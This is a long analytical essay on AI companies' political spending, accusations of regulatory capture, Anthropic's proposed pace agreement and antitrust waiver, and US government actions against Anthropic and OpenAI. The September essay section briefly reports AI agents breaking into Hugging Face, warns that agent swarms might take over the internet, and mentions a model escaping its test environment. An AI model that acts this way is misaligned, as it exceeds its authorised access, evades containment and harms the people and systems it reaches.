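The AI networks spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centers.

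The table below uses White's results, published the morning after the election, for close races that involved AI money. Some of the spending was in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
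| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost to Troy Jackson (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), $612,000 against her | Lost to Don Davis (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost to Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost to Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
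| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Beat Dan Osborn (independent) |

These sums add up to about $7.6 million for candidates who lost and $2.5 million for the winning side. The AI industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general-election race. Stan puts the total there at $4.8 million, all from super PACs linked to Leading the Future. Andrews used the issue against her opponent, calling her "Data Center Darline."

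The spending for Marques and Ricketts and against Evans came from Public First, while the spending in Michigan, Maine and Iowa came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but its own candidate in Alabama also lost.

Every Democrat in the table won, and every Republican except Ricketts lost, whichever AI group had backed them. Democrats did very well nationally, so most of these Republicans would probably have lost even if AI groups had spent nothing. A few million dollars didn't overcome the national swing, but the money may still have had some effect, since Graham might have lost by more without it.

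The AI industry's support may also have hurt candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a voter can oppose a data center without knowing who paid for a candidate's ads. A better test would be whether Graham did worse than Republicans in similar states who had no AI industry money.

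The most expensive defeat was the crypto industry's. Its super PACs spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. In Nebraska, the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, so AI money was a small part of the spending in that race.

### How to read a win rate

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races whose outcome was in doubt from the rest.

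| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Both | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake's candidates were expected to win four-fifths of their races by White's count, which differs slightly from Fairshake's own. This is how the network reached a win rate above 90 percent. If it had supported another 74 favorites and they had all won, its win rate would have risen to 158 out of 166, or 95 percent, even though it would have done no better in the races its money could affect.

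Fairshake won 10 of 18 competitive races, one more than would be expected if each had been a coin flip. Its record is worse when measured by money, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates. It lost three of its four competitive general-election races. It did better in primaries, where the parties don't compete with each other and many voters know little about the candidates, so ads may matter more.

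The AI networks' early records have the same weakness. By early July, 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future had faced primaries and 25 had won, according to CNBC. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races, with Bores the only loss. The two networks had opposing aims, but both could win more than 90 percent of their races because they mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. Buckhout won her North Carolina primary with Leading the Future's help and then lost in November, so she counts as a success only in a tally that stops before the general election.

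Spending on a candidate who is sure to win may still benefit the industry. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge said the industry's goal may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress," since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. To learn whether this works, researchers would have to look at what those members do in committee, which a win rate doesn't measure.

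### Did the threat change what legislators did?

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians." Leading the Future is signaling that it will target anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First is signaling that it will support them. If Leading the Future's signal works, a legislator drops a bill or never writes it, and election results won't show this.

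Newsday reported that Bores warned the spending against him would deter other lawmakers. He had a reason to say so, since the warning made his own race seem more important. Lawmakers can also see unspent money as a threat. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported on Leading the Future's reserve, and the network still had just over $20 million after the election.

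Several politicians visibly weren't deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had proposed an AI transparency bill, which the White House pressured him to drop. He attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his state senate campaign, and won. Illinois passed its law requiring safety audits in May, while Leading the Future was spending millions against Bores. Sledge also noticed general election candidates trying to present themselves as more in favor of AI safety than their opponents.

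These cases show that the threat didn't silence everyone, but they are weak evidence about its overall effect, because legislators who stand up to an industry get more attention than those who quietly back down. A sponsor may also write a milder first draft out of fear, and nobody else would know.

There is no good evidence that Governor Hochul was worried about a super PAC when she demanded the changes that weakened the RAISE Act. She demanded them four months after Leading the Future launched and less than a year before she faced reelection, but California's law gave her a ready-made model for them.

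The crypto industry's allies in Congress are also weak evidence that election spending changes votes. In 2026 crypto super PACs spent about $1 million each to help three House Democrats, Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran, who had all voted for the industry's two main bills. The money may have influenced their votes, or the super PACs may have rewarded people who already agreed with the industry.

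Better evidence would come from comparing legislators who had reason to fear attack ads with legislators who didn't, such as those about to retire. Suppose 30 percent of each group had sponsored an AI safety bill before Leading the Future launched, and a year later the share was 45 percent among those retiring but 33 percent among those facing a difficult primary. Both groups saw the same news about AI, so the 12-point gap would be an estimate of the deterrent effect. The estimate would be rough because retiring legislators are often older and more senior, and may have other reasons to act differently.

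Internal records could also help. If an aide emailed a senator advising them to drop a bill because of Leading the Future, that would be strong evidence that the group influenced the senator on that bill, particularly if the senator had supported it the week before and nothing else had changed.

The next Congress offers another test. White argues that much of these groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which Brown's victory should have reduced. If fear was holding members back, more of them should now be willing to sponsor strict AI bills. But Democrats will control both chambers from January and may introduce more such bills for that reason alone. Stronger evidence would be new sponsorship by members who were already in office, have not changed party or committee, and previously avoided the subject.

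## Is the companies' own call for safety rules a bid for power?

Several AI developers, most prominently Anthropic, now ask the government to regulate them. Critics answer that a large company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and its economics are sound. But the strategy works only if small companies have to obey the rule, and SB 53, the California law at the center of the accusation, mostly exempts them. The critics have a better case against the companies' September 2026 request for permission to coordinate a slowdown with each other.

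### One cost, two companies

Suppose a law makes every AI developer write a safety plan, hire an auditor and report incidents, at a cost of $4 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 20 percent for one with $20 million.

Tansy can't afford to comply and closes. Harrow picks up half of Tansy's sales, or $10 million a year, and keeps 50 cents of each new dollar as profit. Harrow gains $5 million, pays $4 million to comply, and ends up $1 million better off. Harrow could truthfully tell Congress that complying costs it money and still have a selfish reason to want the law.

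An exemption can reverse the result:

| Who has to comply | Harrow pays | Tansy pays | Harrow's overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | $4 million | $4 million | Gains $1 million |
| Companies with over $500 million in revenue | $4 million | Nothing | Loses $4 million |
| Companies that train a model above a computing threshold (Tansy trains only small models) | $4 million | Nothing | Loses $4 million |
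| Companies that train a model above a computing threshold (Tansy trains a large one) | $4 million | $4 million | Gains $1 million |

A revenue threshold exempts Tansy from the rules whatever it builds, while a computing threshold exempts it only as long as its models stay small. The computing threshold is worse for a startup that wants to reach the frontier, but it may be better for the public, because a small company can also build a dangerous model.

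SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act apply their heaviest duties only to companies above both kinds of threshold, and the revenue threshold is $500 million. At Harrow's compliance cost, a company just above that line would spend less than 1 percent of its revenue on compliance. Erick Erickson's September column warns that if Congress creates an approval process keyed to model size, Anthropic will clear the threshold and startups won't. But only startups that want to train very large models would need approval. A startup that can spend $100 million on training can probably find another $4 million for compliance.

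The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a small group of entrenched companies already controls the technology that AI applications depend on. They favor regulating those companies in advance over relying on antitrust suits afterward. If they are right, blocking safety rules would do little to increase competition.

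Google and Meta have lobbied hard to get rid of state AI rules, which also contradicts the theory. If fixed compliance costs protected large AI companies, both should welcome 50 different sets of state rules, because startups would struggle most with them.

Some rules would still favor one large company over another. If developers had to be able to shut down every copy of a model, one that keeps its models on servers it controls could easily comply, while one that lets people download them could not. Erickson names Meta, with its open models, as the competitor with the most to lose from the rules Anthropic wants. He also argues that an audit is a fixed cost, while liability grows with the harm a product does, so a company seeking protection from startups would ask for audits and not mention liability. That test is useful, but Anthropic does better on it than he suggests. In 2024 it proposed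 that companies with poor safety plans should share liability for a catastrophe, which SB 53 doesn't require.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Newsom had signed SB 53 about two weeks earlier, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support it.

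Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing." He said the company would have preferred a national standard and had backed SB 53 only because Washington was moving slowly. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone, and compared a transparency law to the labels on food and medicine.

Dario Amodei replied in a statement on October 21. He pointed to SB 53's revenue threshold and said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The point about customers holds for startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not for those that train competing models, the ones a barrier to entry would keep out. The revenue threshold answers the charge for both groups.

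"Principally responsible" is an exaggeration. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills, many on subjects such as deepfakes, and Anthropic had given only lukewarm support to SB 1047, the most ambitious safety bill. Sacks also had his own motive, since he had kept investments in companies with ties to AI.

The charge of self-interest is stronger for Anthropic's request for limits on chip exports. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accused the company of wanting a "protective moat" of trade restrictions as well as regulations. The export limits may still be good policy, but they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic almost nothing, because it doesn't sell chips.

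### The September essay and its reception

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps:

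1. Each frontier AI developer gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

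The idea of a coordinated pause had been circulating for months. In June, Felstead discussed an Anthropic essay that had raised the possibility, and warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it. By July 28, a public statement about pacing had signatures from 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

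Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably on the day the essay appeared. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Two days later, President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

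The most contentious part of the essay was its request for an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei wrote that the government didn't have to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

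By September 18, Sacks, who was no longer at the White House, had answered. Erickson quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Sacks added that insisting on their own regulatory framework would prove that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture."

### Why the companies might need permission

A good purpose doesn't make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding to keep buildings safe, and the Court rejected the defense. A company's lawyers could reasonably worry that a pact to delay new AI models would be illegal, even with a strong safety rationale.

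*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from joint testing and information sharing that would clearly benefit the public. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption it gives companies that share information about cyberattacks. But the lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law gives companies more room to cooperate than one would expect from the debate over a waiver. For example, they can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

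These positions are compatible if the companies want different things. Existing law probably lets two developers share information about how a model escaped its test environment, but it is much less likely to let them agree that neither will train a larger model before June.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on September 18 in federal court in Northern California. *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. They ask for a jury trial, an order against the alleged agreement, and three times their losses in damages.

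The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the responses to it as acceptance. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

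The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if for-profit companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. That is prudent, because antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and three executives praising a fourth's essay may not be enough to show that. Lehane's statement is more useful to them, but the companies could have worked together on safety for weeks without making a deal about pace. It may also be hard to show that subscribers lost anything, since OpenAI released its Astra model 11 days after the supposed pact. By early December there was no news of a ruling in the case.

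A company's request for permission to coordinate with others is weak evidence of bad intent. If courts treat it as strong evidence, companies will learn to coordinate without asking, and the public will know less about what they agree on.

### "Moat-digging"

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law, also had doubts. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned whether companies could sincerely want more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits among themselves. Companies could sincerely want both if they see the exemption as a stopgap until Congress acts. But an exemption could also weaken the case for a law, because companies could say they had already solved the problem.

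The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article says the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" covering a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than a waiver only for safety conversations, although the second step of Amodei's plan had always included limits on pace. Earlier in 2026, some senators had secured a narrower exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

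A joint slowdown could be profitable even if nobody raised prices. Each company spends heavily on training partly because its rivals do. If they all wait, each saves money and customers have nowhere better to go. The leader benefits most because its lead lasts longer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs the industry's "effective oligopoly" to last unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

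This explains Anthropic's position better than it explains its rivals' support, because OpenAI, Google and xAI would be agreeing to stay behind. They may have thought the savings were worth it or shared Amodei's fears. A slowdown would also help any company that refused to join, so the four would need a way to restrain outsiders. People who call the plan a cartel should therefore worry most about a private agreement on pace combined with a law that binds everyone else to it.

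### Do Anthropic's investors pay for the safety movement?

Sacks also said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." Erickson went further, writing that Anthropic's owners also fund the movement demanding that the government regulate the company. At the end of his column, he disclosed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had written nearly all of it. Claude had also concluded that the facts looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. That conclusion is not additional evidence, and the factual claims Claude wrote need checking.

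Some of the alleged ties between Anthropic and AI safety groups are real. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in Anthropic and funds AI safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes its grants. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic and is one of the largest donors to AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization that distributes much of Moskovitz's giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later became one of the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

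Other claims in the column are wrong or unsupported. Erickson writes that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but the company's May 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. The column, dated September 18, says Senator Sanders had introduced a bill for a new AI agency, but he and Representative Casar didn't unveil it until September 23. Erickson gives no source for the claim that Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on AI safety "advocacy," and grants in this field also pay for technical research. He also tries to use a 2022 scholarship to link Moskovitz to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Even if the scholarship is real, it is very little evidence of why the researcher quit a different organization four years later.

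The phrase "the people who own Anthropic" is also misleading. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in the company, but both lobbied for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed.

The main inference, that these donors fund safety groups to enrich Anthropic, does not fit the history well. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic had any investors. He signed the institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A pause would have hurt Anthropic, which was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, and Amodei writes that the idea "made little sense back then." Moskovitz's philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. More likely, both men worried about AI first and then put money into safety groups and into a company that promised to be careful.

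Their original motives don't remove the conflict of interest. Tallinn's shares could now be worth a great deal, and a group that relies on his grants may hesitate to criticize Anthropic. Groups that take money from an AI company's investors should disclose it whenever they comment on that company or on a law that affects it.

METR's independence matters more, because it is supposed to check Anthropic's work. Anthropic said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff now had employee-like access. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has since chosen METR as one of its four embedded assessors, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought METR was working for Anthropic. But both companies selected their own evaluators. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* points out that nearly everyone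 qualified to judge a frontier model works for an AI company or for an organization that the companies support, and this would still be a problem if Tallinn and Moskovitz sold all their shares.

### The left's version

Critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion of the waiver but want more public control, while he wants less. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for it "a ruse." They accept safety talks between the companies, though, and propose a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He thinks the public should take Amodei seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

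In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue more broadly that technologies companies present as protective can also help them avoid regulation. Synthetic data, for example, can help a company place its use of data outside existing privacy law. Safety evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. On this view, a company gains power when officials adopt its definition of safety, even if no startup closes.

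This is a form of information capture, and it is a real risk in Amodei's first step. If evaluators inside Anthropic mainly check whether the company keeps its own commitments, the company still decides what counts as safe. But while Yew and Judge show that a safety technique can be used this way, the same technique can still prevent harm. Treating every evaluation as a maneuver would be a mistake, because a regulator would also need evaluations to enforce a strict law.

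### What Anthropic gave up in November

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei (2026) described the laws he wanted in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would require companies to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. They would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

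Amodei also addressed the gap that Erickson had noticed. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that AI laws shouldn't weaken existing liability, and that complying with them shouldn't protect a company from being sued. He said states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for the opposite, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it proposed relief from both liability and state rules.

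Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety-related projects such as alignment.

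These decisions are hard to explain with the barrier-to-entry argument. Harrow accepted a $4 million cost because the law imposed the same cost on Tansy, but Anthropic's delay puts no burden on its rivals and gives them six weeks to catch up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic might still gain in other ways, since a reputation for caution attracts some customers and employees, and a voluntary delay makes a request for binding rules more believable. The benefit to the public also looks small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that safety will improve.

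### A selfish request can still be a good rule

Many people with no shares in an AI company want the same kinds of rules. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, more than three years before Amodei called for a slowdown. The experts who advised Governor Newsom recommended outside assessment of frontier models. Their support shows that there are reasons to want these rules besides Anthropic's interests, though it doesn't prove that the rules are wise.

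Opponents of the rules also have financial interests. Meta would benefit if the law left open models unrestricted, and investors in AI startups would benefit if it exempted startups. Dismissing every position backed by a financial motive would exclude the whole industry from the debate.

Asking how a particular rule would work is more useful than asking about the companies' motives. An audit requirement that applied only above a revenue threshold would do little to keep startups out. If it applied to every company, it could close many startups, even if its supporters were sincere. An antitrust waiver is riskier because it removes a restraint on the largest companies, so it should be narrow and temporary, and officials should be present when the companies meet. If Congress requires embedded evaluators, it could also have a public agency choose and pay them, so that Anthropic would no longer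 pick its own examiner.

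## How much power does the US government have over AI companies?

In 2026 the Trump administration shut Anthropic out of military work, forced two of its models offline, and demanded internal documents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It did this without a new law from Congress, so the companies are clearly not the stronger party in every dispute. But officials can more easily use these powers against one company than set a safety rule for the whole industry, which would usually take an act of Congress.

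### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

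Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this order of events, taken from a later court opinion: in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term, which Anthropic refused on February 26. The Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the argument was mostly about who sets the limits.

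President Trump then directed "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic," according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Amazon and Google both sell to the military and have invested in Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement would have forced them to choose between doing business with the military and doing business with Anthropic.

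The formal action was narrower. On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under laws meant to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported.

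Hours after the February deadline, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the department. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. However, the contract language OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" and tied those limits largely to existing law. The department did not accept the terms Anthropic wanted, though it may have accepted a softer version of them.

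### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 26 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocked one designation and Trump's wider ban for the time being |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Left the other designation in force during the case |
| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down the first designation |
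| September 25 | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Upheld the second, 2–1 |

In the August decision, Judge Rita Lin wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be strange if it truly feared sabotage.

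The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that building Claude further into its systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Differences between the statutes may help explain why the two courts disagreed. The statute before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary," while the one before the D.C. Circuit says "any person," which is easier to apply to an American company. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, though Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

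One valid designation is enough to keep Anthropic out of Pentagon work. On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

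OpenAI gained business from its rival's punishment, but the wider industry had reason to worry about the precedent. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called the September ruling troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors.

### The FTC's subpoenas

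On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue before it accuses anyone of breaking the law. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the demands concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

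The legal basis is the commission's power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. This power suits cases where a company overstated its product's safety to customers. It fits less well when a model harms someone who never dealt with the company, and it doesn't let the commission write general rules on how to train models. Companies that advertise their caution are also more exposed, since they have made more promises they could break.

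The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company pitched its stock offering to investors. The commission said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them. Anthropic had already warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. That inference is weak because we don't know who else received a demand.

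The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that oversees AI policy. In early October the force accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. No federal AI safety statute authorizes this requirement, so companies probably obey it mainly because officials could hurt them in other ways.

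### The NSA's reported request

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes and protects government communications. On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and that any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, partly because it feared China would steal the results, but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputes the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

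The two companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, did not mention an NSA request or announce a pause. Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the NSA did ask for a pause, the companies seem to have accepted the secrecy but argued against pausing.

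The episode also shows how much the government depends on the companies, since its warnings drew on their private disclosures. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the administration coordinated their statements to calm the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the occasion to remind developers of their promises in the September accord.

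VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how the government handled the encryption problem. If his account is right, federal oversight is stronger than the voluntary testing program suggests, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

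### What officials can do without Congress

Congress created most of these powers long before the current dispute over AI. An official acting alone can often use them, at least until a court blocks the action.

| Lever | What officials can do alone | What they can't do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | Refuse to buy, or insist on new terms | Bar a supplier from other contractors' work without grounds in a statute |
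| Export licenses | Require a license before foreigners may use a model | License all AI models for ordinary domestic use |
| Investigations | Demand documents and testimony | Force a company that refuses to comply, without going to court |
| Security powers | Test models that companies submit, and ask for a delay | Require every developer to pass a test before release |
| Data center permits | Speed up or slow down federal approvals | Override state and local approvals, or rewrite environmental statutes |

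Export controls had the most dramatic effect. A June 12 Commerce Department directive made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, including for Americans. Gioino reports that the five Democratic senators also asked in their August letter what legal authority supported the order and which agencies made such decisions. Officials were gentler with OpenAI, making a request about GPT-5.6 rather than issuing an order.

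The federal government has less control through permits, because many data centers need approval mainly from state and local authorities, such as the Michigan township that OpenAI's partners sued. Federal officials have more say when a project uses federal land or needs a federal environmental permit. Trump has mostly used this power to help developers build faster.

### Capture, or reward and punishment?

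These cases are good evidence against Dulani's claim that the tech oligarchs control Washington. A government under the AI industry's control would probably not blacklist a leading developer, take its models offline and subpoena its largest rival. The cases don't refute narrower claims, such as the claim that Sacks stopped an executive order.

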